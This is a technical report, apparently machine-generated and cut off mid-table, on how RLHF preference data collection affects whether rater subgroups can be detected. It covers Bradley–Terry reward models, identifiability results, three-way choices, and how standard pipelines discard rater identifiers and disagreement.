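# Designing preference data collection so that rater subgroups stay detectable

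## What is a rater subgroup, and when does a dataset let us detect one?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model using people's judgements of its answers. A rater reads a prompt and two or more responses, then picks the one they prefer. Developers collect many thousands of these comparisons, train a second model to predict the choices, and adjust the language model to produce responses that the second model scores highly. The raters, who are often paid contractors, sometimes disagree because they are careless or the answers are nearly identical, but some disagreement comes from groups of people who reliably want different responses. Whether an analyst can find those groups later depends largely on what data the developers collected and kept.

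### How comparisons train a model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early and influential version of the procedure, which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The team hired about 40 contractors through a screening test. The contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers. The contractors then ranked the model's outputs on about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model to predict which output a contractor would prefer. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to earn higher scores from the reward model, using 31,000 further prompts with no human labels. Because this last step uses the reward model in place of the raters, it cannot recover a preference that the reward model failed to learn.

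RLHF is now one of several training stages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) places it between instruction tuning, which mostly teaches format, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. RLHF is used for style and for preferences that nobody can write down as a rule, and groups of people are likely to differ on both.

The standard reward model rests on the Bradley–Terry model. Each response *y* to a prompt *x* gets a score *r*(*x*, *y*), and the chance that a rater picks response A over response B is

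$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}}$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. A difference of zero gives a 50% chance, and a difference of about 1.39 gives 80%. Training fits the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising −log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)) summed over all pairs, where σ turns a score difference into a probability.

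The formula has no term for who is choosing. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but isn't given to the reward model. Their first example is the rater's identity. They imagine a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer information about things other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. RLHF therefore trains the chatbot to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but badly hurts the students who needed the information.

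### Known and latent subgroups

A rater subgroup is a set of raters whose choices differ from other raters' in the same direction across many items. An item is a fixed prompt with a fixed set of candidate responses. One unusual answer does not make a subgroup, and neither do a dozen raters who each disagree with the majority on a different item.

A known subgroup is defined by a recorded trait, such as age, country or income. A latent subgroup has no such label, so an analyst has to infer it from the raters' choices. The low-income students in the Pell Grant story are a known subgroup if the company asks about income and a latent one if it doesn't.

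*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells a chatbot about a loss. Some people prefer a reply that affirms the user's faith, while others prefer a secular one. In an invented example adapted from this illustration, suppose that 90% of raters pick the secular reply over the religious one with probability 0.8, and the remaining 10% pick it with probability 0.2. The dataset contains several anchor items, which the team deliberately gives to many raters, and every anchor item offers this same kind of contrast.

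Across all raters, the secular reply wins 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). A Bradley–Terry model that fits this rate puts the secular reply 1.05 points ahead. The model would put it 1.39 points ahead if fitted to the majority alone, and 1.39 points behind if fitted to the minority alone. The minority therefore only narrows the reward model's gap from 1.39 to 1.05, and tuning still pushes the language model towards the secular reply for everybody.

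A recorded trait helps, though perhaps less than one would hope. If the team had asked about exactly the right trait, one comparison per rater would be enough to reveal one group that chooses the secular reply 80% of the time and another that chooses it 20% of the time. Real traits match these groups less exactly. Suppose 30% of raters describe themselves as religious, and they include everyone in the second group. If that group makes up a third of the religious raters and the other two thirds choose like everyone else, religious raters as a whole choose the secular reply 60% of the time, compared with 80% for everyone else. The analyst sees a real difference between two known subgroups, but may well conclude that religious raters in general are a bit less keen on secular condolences.

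### Three levels of detection

"Detecting a subgroup" can mean three things, and they make different demands on the data.

The least demanding of these is to show that raters differ stably at all. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), a study of datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses, found that raters diverged on about 39% of pairs. Raters can split on a pair because they want different things or because the responses are about equally good. We can separate these explanations by looking at how each person answers on several occasions. In the running example, any single rater, from either group, gives different answers to two anchor items 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), while two raters drawn at random differ 38.5% of the time (2 × 0.74 × 0.26). Raters therefore agree with themselves more than with each other, and the gap shows persistent disagreement, which is the variation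 between raters' stable tendencies.

Statisticians usually state this as a covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. It is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. If a secular choice scores +1 and a religious one −1, two answers from the same rater have an average product of 0.36 and each answer averages 0.48, so the covariance is 0.36 − 0.23 = 0.13. For answers from two randomly drawn raters, it is zero. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that the covariance of one rater's repeated answers equals the variance between raters' tendencies, and that the gap between the two disagreement rates is half of that covariance (here 0.065, the difference between 32% and 38.5%). Their proof concerns the same question asked twice, but in the running example two anchor items can stand in for the repeated question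 because all the anchor items offer the same contrast. The proof also assumes that the two answers are independent once the rater's tendency is fixed. A rater who remembers a first answer and repeats it for consistency would inflate the covariance.

The next level is to estimate how many groups there are and what each of them prefers. A quantity is identifiable from a given kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would determine it uniquely. Suppose an infinite number of raters each answer exactly two anchor items. The analyst can then determine the 74% rate and the 0.13 covariance exactly. But a different population, with two groups of equal size that choose the secular reply 92% and 56% of the time, has the same overall rate and covariance. Each pattern of two answers is as common in one population as in the other, yet in the second nobody leans towards the religious reply. Two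 linked answers per rater therefore identify the amount of persistent disagreement, but not the number of groups or what each prefers. Longer runs of answers from each person narrow the possibilities.

A population may also have no distinct subgroups. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, showing each person 20 prompts with model-generated responses that the researchers had curated by hand to express contrasting values. People varied a great deal within every country, but their scores had a single peak near the middle and did not separate into clear groups. This suggests that the two groups in the running example are a simplification. A clustering algorithm set to find two clusters will return two whether or not the population has them.

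The most demanding level of detection is assigning a particular rater to a group. Even an analyst who knows the true make-up of the population cannot do this from one answer. Of every 100 raters who judge one anchor item, about 8 from the minority and 18 from the majority will pick the religious reply, because majority members choose it a fifth of the time. A rater who picks it once therefore has only a 31% chance (8/26) of being in the minority. A second religious choice raises that chance to 64%. Recruiting ten thousand more raters would sharpen the estimates of what each group wants, but only more answers from this rater would help show which group they belong to.

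### What a record has to contain

Here is one comparison from the running example, as a careful team might store it and as preference datasets usually present it.

| Field | Full record | Usual three-field record |
|---|---|---|
| Rater identifier | R-0417 | – |
| Session | second session, 14 May | – |
| Item | anchor item 12 | – |
| Prompt | "My mother died on Sunday and I can't think straight." | the same text |
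| Responses shown | secular reply on the left, religious reply on the right | – |
| Choice | right | chosen: religious reply; rejected: secular reply |
| Recorded traits | age 45–54, Brazil | – |

The rater identifier is a code that links all of one person's comparisons without naming the person. Every calculation in the last few paragraphs that involved "the same rater" depends on it. Recording the session helps an analyst distinguish a passing mood from a lasting tendency. The item code lets an analyst find everyone who faced the same choice, although it could often be reconstructed by matching the texts. The position of each reply on the screen matters because some people favour whatever is on the left. If the secular reply always appeared there, those people could be mistaken for a subgroup with firm views on religion.

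The right-hand column is all that the Bradley–Terry loss requires. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, describes typical preference data in just this form: a prompt, the preferred completion and the rejected one. Strength of preference tends to go as well. Some early projects asked raters to place their preference on an eight-point scale and then, as Lambert, in *Preference Data*, points out, reduced the answer to a binary signal for training. Once a team has stored comparisons from many raters together with nothing to show which came from the same person, the data are pooled, and without further assumptions about how raters behave, pooled forced choices cannot separate a divided population from a uniformly undecided one, as Saravanan and colleagues prove. (The assumptions can do real work: *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) recovers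 two clusters without identifiers in a toy setting by assuming the correct model of the raters.)

Releasing comparisons without linking them to raters can withhold a lot of information about individual raters. Zhang and colleagues count 169,352 comparisons from 115 raters in HH, an open dataset from the AI company Anthropic. That averages nearly 1,500 per person, far more than the median of 19 in PRISM, a dataset built to capture diverse opinions, or the median of 67 in Community Alignment, which Zhang and colleagues collected themselves. Unlike the other two, HH does not show which rater made each comparison, so outside researchers can study individual raters only in the two datasets with far fewer answers from each.

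Four decisions, all taken before the first label arrives, settle most of this:

- The number of comparisons each rater makes limits how much anyone can learn about a single person.
- Storing a rater identifier, or not, determines whether those comparisons stay linked.
- The choice of items that raters share determines whether their answers are directly comparable, and whether the items touch on anything the groups disagree about.
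- Oversampling, which means recruiting a group in a larger proportion than its share of the target population, determines whether a small group supplies enough raters to study.

### Why anyone would want the groups

One reason to detect subgroups is to audit whose preferences a reward model reflects. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labellers and researchers. Elle had seven open reward models score the possible answers to public opinion questions, then compared the scores with how 60 demographic groups in the United States had answered. The models differed in how well they matched people overall, but the order of the groups from best to worst matched tended to be similar across models (an average rank correlation of 0.67), with the closest match to Southerners with less formal education. The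 order was very similar across models for groups defined by income, but barely so for groups defined by citizenship. An audit like this needs only known subgroups and an outside survey. To trace a mismatch back to the raters who supplied the training comparisons, an auditor would also need to know those raters' traits.

A second use is weighting, either to correct for a group that the team under-recruited or to count how strongly people care as well as how many of them there are. Standard training on anonymous comparisons does neither. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, given unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, this training ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by their average chance of beating the others. Suppose the minority in the running example felt so strongly that they picked the secular reply one time in a million. Their Bradley–Terry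 score for it would be nearly 14 points below their score for the religious reply, and averaging everyone's score differences would put the religious reply ahead. The pooled comparisons would still favour the secular reply, 72% to 28%. A fair objection to such averages is that one person's score points may not be comparable with another's. But a developer who wants the average across users cannot get it from anonymous preferences, as *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) also shows.

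The remaining use is personalisation, giving the bereaved user the reply that this user would want. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes methods that alternate between guessing each rater's latent type and re-estimating what each type prefers, and that end with a separately tuned model for each type. These methods need the third level of detection both to assign raters to types during training and to assign each new user afterwards, when that user may have expressed very few preferences. An audit would need only reliable estimates of what each group wants, even if nobody could say which group rater R-0417 belongs to.

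## Can subgroups be recovered from pooled comparisons with no rater identifiers?

In the running example, the 90% majority picks the secular condolence with probability 0.8 and the 10% minority picks it with probability 0.2, so it wins 74% of the time overall. If each comparison comes from a different rater and the team stores no identifiers, the team can't distinguish this population from one in which every rater picks the secular condolence with probability 0.74. More comparisons of this kind wouldn't help, because both populations produce independent choices that are each secular with probability 0.74.

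Collecting more comparisons doesn't by itself reveal subgroups, but covering a variety of prompts sometimes can. Real datasets cover thousands of prompts, and two groups with different values may leave a trace in the overall pattern of wins and losses. However, the known methods for detecting that trace need data that developers rarely collect. And when two groups have exactly opposite preferences, pairwise choices can't distinguish the smaller group from people with no preferences at all.

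### Opposite tastes cancel on every pair

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove the basic impossibility result in a few lines. They describe each response by a list of features ψ(*x*, *y*), which might include how brief it is or how religious it sounds. Each rater has a matching list of weights β, and scores a response by the weighted sum β·ψ. Now suppose half of the raters have weights β and the other half have exactly the opposite weights, −β. If *d* is the difference between the features of responses A and B, the pooled rate is

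$$P(A \succ B) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma(\beta \cdot d) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma(-\beta \cdot d) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

because σ(−*t*) = 1 − σ(*t*). Every pair of responses to every prompt comes out at 50%, whatever β is. A population split over brevity gives the same pooled data as a population split over religion, and so does a population that doesn't care about anything.

The algebra for an exact half-and-half split also covers the running example. Suppose the 10% minority wants the reverse of what the majority wants on every prompt, not only on condolences. If each minority rater is matched with one majority rater, the two together pick A half the time on any comparison, as two indifferent raters would. So the 90/10 population has the same pooled rate on every comparison as a population with 80% majority raters and 20% who are indifferent to everything. On the condolence items, that second population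 gives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74.

More generally, if each rater follows the Bradley–Terry model, pooled pair rates depend only on how far the raters with each taste outnumber those with the opposite taste. A model of "most people, plus some careless raters" will therefore fit perfectly even when the apparent carelessness comes from a minority with the opposite taste, and an analyst who fits it may then try to remove the supposedly careless raters from the data.

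### How much one rate leaves open

The cancellation proof assumes a specific formula for how raters choose. Saravanan and colleagues drop that assumption and ask what one can infer from a pooled rate alone. They also allow for raters who have no strict preference between two responses, either because the responses are equally good or because the rater can't compare them. A forced-choice interface makes these raters pick one anyway, so the data doesn't show that they had no preference.

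For a given pair, let *m* be a rater's chance of preferring A minus their chance of preferring B, and let *a* be their chance of having no strict preference. Three numbers then describe the population: μ is the average of *m*, τ is the variance of *m* between raters (the persistent disagreement), and α is the average of *a*. If raters settle their ties by flipping a fair coin, the pooled share choosing A is (1 + μ)/2, so pooled data determine μ. The other two numbers can lie anywhere in the region

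$$0 \le \alpha \le 1 - |\mu|, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1 - \alpha - \mu^2$$

Both limits hold because a rater who has no preference a fraction *a* of the time can lean towards either response by at most 1 − *a*, so |*m*| ≤ 1 − *a*. Averaging this over raters gives the first limit. Averaging *m*² gives the second, since *m*² is never larger than |*m*|. Saravanan and colleagues also show how to construct a population for every point in the region, so no analysis of the same data could shrink the region.

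At a pooled rate of 50%, μ is zero and the region is a triangle. Its corners correspond to three very different populations, which a developer would want to treat differently.

| Population behind a 50% rate | τ | α | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rater wavers, preferring A on half of all occasions and B on the other half | 0 | 0 | Average out the noise |
| Half of the raters always prefer A and half always prefer B | 1 | 0 | Personalise |
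| Nobody has a preference, and everyone flips a coin | 0 | 1 | Ask a better question, or let raters abstain |

In the running example, μ is 0.48. The pooled data are consistent with up to 52% of answers being hidden ties. Persistent disagreement could be anywhere from zero, if all raters are alike, to 0.77, if 74% of raters always choose the secular reply and 26% never do. Its true value is 0.13.

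If two populations share the same pooled rates, any test for telling them apart from pooled choices must be wrong at least half the time for one of them. Saravanan and colleagues illustrate this with simulated populations that each needed one of the three treatments in the table. A rule for picking the treatment from 512 pooled choices per pair did little better than guessing.

Assuming that raters settle ties with a fair coin is generous. If they tend to choose the longer response, for example, the pooled rate mixes real preferences with that habit, and even μ is uncertain. Asking the same rater twice would identify τ, and letting raters abstain would identify α, but both have to be planned before collection starts.

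This theorem makes no assumption about how a rater's answers to different pairs are related. Finding groups in pooled comparisons requires such an assumption, and the Bradley–Terry model is the obvious candidate.

### What a pooled reward model learns

To see how the assumption could help, take three replies to the bereaved user: a religious consolation, a few words of plain sympathy, and a practical list of what to do next. Suppose that 60% of raters rank them in that order, while 40% put plain sympathy first, the practical list second and the religious consolation last. For simplicity, suppose also that raters always follow their rankings.

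The religious reply beats plain sympathy 60% of the time, and plain sympathy beats the practical list 100% of the time. If all raters shared one set of Bradley–Terry scores, the religious reply would score above plain sympathy and therefore far above the practical list, so it would beat the list almost always. But it beats the list only 60% of the time. An analyst who trusts the Bradley–Terry model for individuals can conclude, without rater identifiers, that these raters are not all alike.

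Standard reward-model training ignores this clue. It gives each response one score and settles for the scores that fit best. When every pair is equally common, the best-fitting scores are the ones that reproduce each response's average win rate, so a higher average means a higher score. This is the Borda count that Siththaranjan and colleagues identified:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \succ b)$$

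Here 𝒜 is the set of responses under comparison. Leaving out each reply's comparison with itself, which doesn't affect the order, plain sympathy wins 70% of its comparisons on average, the religious reply 60% and the practical list 20%. The reward model therefore ranks plain sympathy first, although 60% of raters prefer the religious reply to it. If the team had not generated the practical list, the religious reply would have ranked first. So the ranking depends on which other responses were compared, and the final scores don't show that the raters formed two groups.

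Borda count also rewards tactical voting, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the 60% pretended to like plain sympathy least, its average would fall to 40% and their favourite would win. With pooled data, nobody could check whether the raters who ranked plain sympathy last had seemed to like it on other prompts.

#### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a modification, distributional preference learning, that keeps some of what a single score loses. The reward model gives each response a distribution of possible scores. In one version the distribution is a bell curve with mean *M* and standard deviation *S*, and the chance that A beats B is

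$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{M_A - M_B}{\sqrt{S_A^2 + S_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version spreads probability over a fixed list of score values.

A toy experiment shows where the spread comes from. The options were numbers between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, an option was worth its own value to everyone. From 0.8 upwards, it was worth either double its value or nothing, depending on a coin flip hidden from the model. An option in this upper range wins half of its comparisons with options below 0.8, however high or low their values. No single score can fit that pattern, but a wide distribution can, and the method assigned wide distributions to the options above 0.8.

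They then tested the method on HH, Anthropic's dataset. Raters had chosen the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half, but the training data did not show which instruction applied. The method computes *r*², the share of variation in scores that the text explains. It was 0.89 for a model trained on the helpfulness half, 0.77 for one trained on the harmlessness half, and 0.53 for one trained on both. The drop shows that something unrecorded was affecting the choices. The absolute numbers are harder to interpret, since the second version of the method gave only 0.63 on the same helpfulness data.

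The flag is useful even if nobody knows what caused it. When the team scored each response by a value from the bottom of its distribution, the second version gave an unsafe answer to a jailbreak prompt the higher score 13% of the time, compared with 25% for a standard reward model. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell from 68% to 66%.

However, the method can't distinguish a subgroup from scattered dissent. Its loss function treats the scores of the two responses as independent random draws, with new draws for every comparison. Suppose it assigns a wide distribution to the secular reply on each of a hundred prompts about grief. The same 10% of raters could dislike all hundred replies, or a different 10% could just as easily dislike each one, in which case there is no subgroup in this report's sense. The method has no term for whether the same person dissents from one prompt to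 the next, and such a term couldn't be estimated from pooled data. Siththaranjan and colleagues also count momentary irrationality as hidden context, along with the rater's identity, so a wide distribution could reflect raters who waver rather than raters who disagree with each other. A wide distribution is therefore a good reason to look more closely at a response, but it isn't evidence of a subgroup.

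### When pairwise rates do reveal two groups

When one set of scores can't explain the win rates, as with the three condolences, an analyst might be able to find two sets that can, one for each group, together with the groups' sizes. Suppose there are exactly two groups, each of which follows its own Bradley–Terry model, and the analyst knows the exact pooled win rate for every pair among five or more responses. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, prove that in nearly every such case only one combination of scores and group sizes fits, apart from swapping the names of the groups. Randomly chosen scores and sizes would be an exception with probability zero.

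Four responses are too few because they leave more unknowns than equations. Only score differences matter, so each group has one fewer free score than there are responses. With four responses, the two groups have six unknown scores in total, and the size of the first group is a seventh unknown, but there are only six pair rates. Five responses give ten pair rates for nine unknowns.

That alone doesn't guarantee a unique answer, because the equations aren't linear. The proof rewrites them as polynomials and applies a result from algebraic geometry. There are always at least two solutions, the truth and the truth with the subgroup names swapped. If there are exactly two at one suitable test point, there are exactly two almost everywhere. The researchers used computer algebra to check such a point.

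This is consistent with the cancellation argument, because exactly opposite groups are among the theorem's exceptions. The 90/10 population and its double, with 80% majority raters and 20% indifferent ones, are both two-group populations, and they have the same pooled rates on every pair. It is only limited reassurance that such exceptions have probability zero, because people's values aren't picked at random, and on a polarising subject one group may want roughly the reverse of what the other wants. If the groups are nearly opposite, the theorem implies that the pooled rates differ from those of the indifferent double, but the differences may be far too small to measure.

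Subgroups are harder to recover when tastes vary continuously. In the five-country survey behind *Cultivating Pluralism*, people's scores had a single peak near the middle. With raters on both sides of neutral, many will have near-opposites in the population, so cancellation is no longer rare. The theorem doesn't cover this case, or even three distinct groups, which the researchers leave for future work.

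Recovery also requires exact rates. Estimating one rate near 50% with a standard error of one percentage point takes 2,500 judgements, so estimating rates for all ten pairs of five responses to a single prompt takes 25,000. In ordinary preference data, each prompt usually comes with its own freshly generated responses, and most pairs appear once. A single judgement records which response one person picked, which isn't enough to estimate a rate.

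An analyst could treat many similar pairs as one pair, for example all those that contrast a secular reply with a religious one. But the analyst would have to know in advance which contrasts divide people, and assume that the pairs are equivalent. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also leave open whether any method could find the two sets of scores with a reasonable amount of data and computing time. Several earlier methods for separating such groups used richer data, such as full rankings or several comparisons known to come from the same kind of user.

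#### Iced coffee and hot coffee

*A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* describes a simulation in which two people compare coffees served at random temperatures. One likes iced coffee and the other likes it hot, and the dataset doesn't record who made which choice. A standard model, which assumes a single rater, learned to serve lukewarm coffee that neither of them enjoys. A model that assumed two raters separated their tastes.

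Several things made this easy. Temperature is a single number, so simulated comparisons can cover the whole range densely enough for the model to learn the pooled rate for practically any pair of temperatures. The researchers also gave the model the number of raters, two, and the correct formula for how each one chooses. Finally, the raters' tastes differed without being opposite, because the iced-coffee drinker was much fussier about the exact temperature and both disliked extremes.

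The researchers then moved to sentences, with one simulated rater who liked short ones and another who liked long ones. There are vastly more possible pairs of sentences than of coffee temperatures, so their roughly 33,000 comparisons could sample only a tiny fraction. The single-rater model again produced a compromise, with many medium-length sentences. This time the two-rater approach failed to separate the groups. The researchers' suggested remedies include recording a rater identifier, and recording age or location where these predict people's preferences.

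The method failed on an easy test, with exactly two simulated raters and a single obvious difference between them, so I don't expect it to do better on real people who differ in subtler ways. A better algorithm might still recover subgroups from pooled text comparisons.

### Choosing one response out of three

Chidambaram and colleagues offer a different solution that also needs no rater identifiers. Each rater picks the best of three responses instead of the better of two.

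We can add a neutral condolence to the earlier secular and religious ones, with every rater scoring it exactly halfway between the other two. The Bradley–Terry formula extends to three responses by making the chance of picking one equal to *e* to the power of its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all three. A majority rater picks the secular reply over the religious one 80% of the time when offered only those two. When offered all three, the same rater picks the secular reply 57% of the time, the neutral one 29% and the religious one 14%. A minority rater has the secular and religious figures swapped. The table shows what a team would observe in four populations.

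| Population | Secular beats religious in a pair | Secular chosen from three | Neutral chosen from three | Religious chosen from three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half majority type, half minority type | 50% | 35.7% | 28.6% | 35.7% |
| Everyone indifferent | 50% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 90% majority type, 10% minority type | 74% | 52.9% | 28.6% | 18.6% |
| 80% majority type, 20% indifferent | 74% | 52.4% | 29.5% | 18.1% |

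The first two populations are identical on every pair, as are the last two, but the three-way choices differ. People with a firm view in either direction seldom pick the neutral reply, so if it is chosen less often from three than the pair rates predict, that is a sign of division. Someone who picks the secular reply from three has placed it above both alternatives, so the record contains two comparisons by the same person, which stay linked after pooling.

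The differences are small, however. Fewer than 1,000 choices would usually be enough to tell the first population from the second, but telling the third from the fourth, the problem in the running example, would take well over 10,000 choices on this one set of replies.

#### The conditions

The general theorem comes from economics, where Jeremy Fox and colleagues proved it in 2012 for models of consumer choice. As Chidambaram and colleagues restate it, an infinite number of raters who each make one choice among three or more responses determine the whole distribution of the weights β. This covers continuous distributions as well as distinct groups. The theorem has conditions beyond the extra response:

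- Each rater's score is a weighted sum of known features, and choices follow the extended Bradley–Terry formula.
- Extreme weights are not too common. The technical requirement, called the Carleman condition, holds for most familiar distributions, including the normal.
- The features vary freely in every direction around zero. If no two responses ever differ in religious tone, no analysis can recover what people think of it.
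- A rater's weights are independent of the responses they see. Random assignment achieves this, but letting raters write their own prompts may not, since religious people may ask more religious questions.

The first condition is the hardest to meet. Nobody has a complete list of the features that matter in a piece of text, and people may not judge replies by a weighted sum of features. If cautious raters prefer whichever reply looks like the safe middle option, the neutral reply will do better than predicted and hide a real division. Chidambaram and colleagues describe extending the theory beyond weighted sums as an open question.

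#### The experiments

Chidambaram and colleagues tested three-way choices on simulated people, using phrases from a personality questionnaire such as "act wild and crazy". Two of their three invented personalities were exact opposites, each making up 30% of the population, and the third made up 40%. Each person made one choice, from either two phrases or three. An algorithm alternated between guessing which type each person belonged to and tuning a separate language model for each type. For each personality, the researchers reported the results of whichever tuned model suited it best.

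| Accuracy in predicting each personality's choices | First opposite | Second opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 53% | 51% | 67% |
| Separate models, choices from two | 52% | 55% | 65% |
| Separate models, choices from three | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Separate models, true types known | 76% | 77% | 71% |

Guessing would score 50%. Three-way choices helped with the two opposed personalities, as the theory predicts, but they closed only about a quarter of the gap between two-way choices and knowing the true types for the first personality, and about an eighth for the second. For the third personality, three-way choices did slightly worse than two-way choices, and a single model for everyone did better than either.

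It's also unclear how much of the gain comes from restored identifiability. A choice among three options carries more information than a choice between two, so almost any method might improve. A cruder baseline, which grouped people by the wording of the phrases they chose, also improved by half a point to two points with three-way choices. Because all the choices came from the assumed formula, the experiment can't show whether the method works with human raters.

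Despite the paper's subtitle, *The Necessity of Ternary Preferences*, its impossibility proof covers only raters who each make a single two-way comparison. The counterexample fails if a team links two answers by the same person. In the half-and-half population, a rater's answers to two condolence items would agree 68% of the time, compared with 50% for raters who choose at random. The gap is 18 percentage points, compared with about five for the neutral reply in the three-way version. Linking ordinary comparisons therefore looks like the stronger option for a team that can store identifiers, and three-way choices are mainly of interest for teams that can't.

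Some teams already collect more than pairwise comparisons. When a rater ranks several responses, the ranking shows which one that rater would pick from any three of them. The team keeps this information only if it stores each ranking as a unit. Splitting the rankings into unlinked pairs produces pooled comparisons again, with the same ambiguity.

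## Why do standard RLHF pipelines throw the needed information away?

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had contractors rank four to nine responses to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per ranking. They put all the pairs from one ranking into the same training batch, because the reward model overfitted after a single pass when they shuffled the pairs into one dataset. The link between the pairs had no further effect, since the loss adds up the pairs one by one and fits a single score to each response.

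Projects lose much of the information an analyst would need as a side effect of sensible decisions about other things. They never collect some of it, because they hire similar raters or give each item to only one person. They collect the rest but then average it away, ignore it in training or leave it out of the published files. A company that wants to fix the problem later can recover only the information it collected, by going back to its old files.

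### Hiring the raters

Rater R-0417 may have to pass a test before judging any condolences. Ouyang and colleagues chose their contractors partly for how well they spotted sensitive content and how often they agreed with the researchers on a labelling task. The researchers wanted raters who were alert to the preferences of different demographic groups, but selecting raters for agreement can exclude a minority by accident.

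In a hypothetical 50-item screening test, ten items offer a choice between a secular condolence and a religious one, and the researchers always prefer the secular reply. On the other 40 items, all applicants agree with the researchers 80% of the time. If the pass mark is 38, about 81% of majority raters pass, but only about 11% of minority raters do. The minority makes up 10% of applicants but about 1.4% of those who pass, so a team of 40 would include fewer than one minority rater on average, and careful record-keeping cannot fix that later.

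InstructGPT's own figures show no sign of this. The team hired a second group from the same vendors without the screening test, and these raters agreed with each other 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened group. They also preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's at about the same rate as the screened raters.

Another of the team's checks could miss a reward model that fails a minority of raters. The researchers divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices of raters they had not been trained on, and 72.4% for raters they had, so they carry over to other people from the same pool. But if each of the five groups had the 90/10 mix of the running example, a model that always predicted the secular reply would be right 74% of the time in every group while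 getting the minority wrong 80% of the time.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a different approach to hiring. Anthropic collected the HH dataset without filtering workers on agreement, and largely let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The researchers spot-checked the workers' writing instead, on the theory that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also judge well. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as valuable as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. When they later compared the workers' choices with their own, they agreed only about 63% of the time.

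This policy is better for minorities, but the crowd was small. At an early stage, about 20 workers had produced roughly 80% of the data, so the average of nearly 1,500 comparisons per rater in HH may be misleading. If the same share held for the whole dataset, those 20 people made nearly 6,800 comparisons each and the other 95 made about 360 each. A subgroup that made up a tenth of the prolific raters would contain only two people. Bai and colleagues also recruited mainly in the United States, because data from international workers had seemed considerably worse in spot checks, though they note that they did not study this systematically.

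With teams this small, recording labellers' traits doesn't help much either. OpenAI sent its labellers a demographic survey along with a satisfaction survey, and 19 people answered the satisfaction survey. The 5% of labellers who were Brazilian were therefore probably one person, so an analyst couldn't tell a Brazilian preference from that person's own taste.

### Giving each item to one person

Ouyang and colleagues say that most comparisons received a label from only one contractor, "for cost reasons". They acknowledge that several labels per example would have helped them find where contractors disagree. They add that the average preference may be the wrong target when contractors disagree, for instance when a text disproportionately affects a minority group.

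Meta made a similar choice for its Llama 2 models, for which it gathered about 1.4 million binary comparisons. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what AI companies have published about their alignment data, quotes Meta's explanation that this format allowed it to "maximize the diversity of collected prompts".

Subgroups may still be detectable when each item gets only one answer. If R-0417 judged 200 different condolences and the team stored the identifier, a pattern could emerge. But the raters for Llama 2 and HH also wrote their own prompts. If one rater asks mostly about prayer and another mostly about spreadsheets, a difference between their choices may come from what they asked about. In HH, each conversation also continued from the response the rater picked, and a typical conversation contained about four comparisons. Two people who opened with the same question could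 soon be judging quite different responses.

### Turning several answers into one

Raters often tell the developer more than which response they preferred. OpenAI encouraged raters to mark responses of similar quality as ties and asked for a quality score from 1 to 7, but it dropped the ties before training the reward model. Anthropic recorded how strongly raters preferred the chosen response, but Bai and colleagues left out the weakest preferences and treated the rest as equal.

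Ties would have shown how many raters had no preference, which forced choices conceal. Dropping weak preferences can also change the apparent size of a group. If most people mildly prefer the secular reply while a few strongly prefer the religious one, the filter removes mainly secular choices and the minority looks larger than it is. Llama 2 is a partial exception, because Meta's loss function trains the reward model to score two responses further apart when the rater reported a stronger preference. However, the reward model still gives each response the same score for every rater.

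Some projects do pay several people to judge the same item, but then combine their answers. A well-known example is HelpSteer2, a preference dataset from NVIDIA. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) reports that the dataset originally provided only the mean of five raters' scores, and that NVIDIA released the individual scores in a later update. A mean can hide disagreement between raters. If all five give a response 3 out of 5, the mean is 3, but it is also 3 if the scores are 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5 because two raters hate the response, two love it and one is lukewarm.

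Taking majority votes and discarding items on which raters disagree also distort the data, but in another way. In the running example, individual raters pick the secular reply 74% of the time. The table shows what happens if a team draws new raters for each anchor item and processes their answers before training.

| Processing | Labels favouring the secular reply | Bradley–Terry gap |
|---|---|---|
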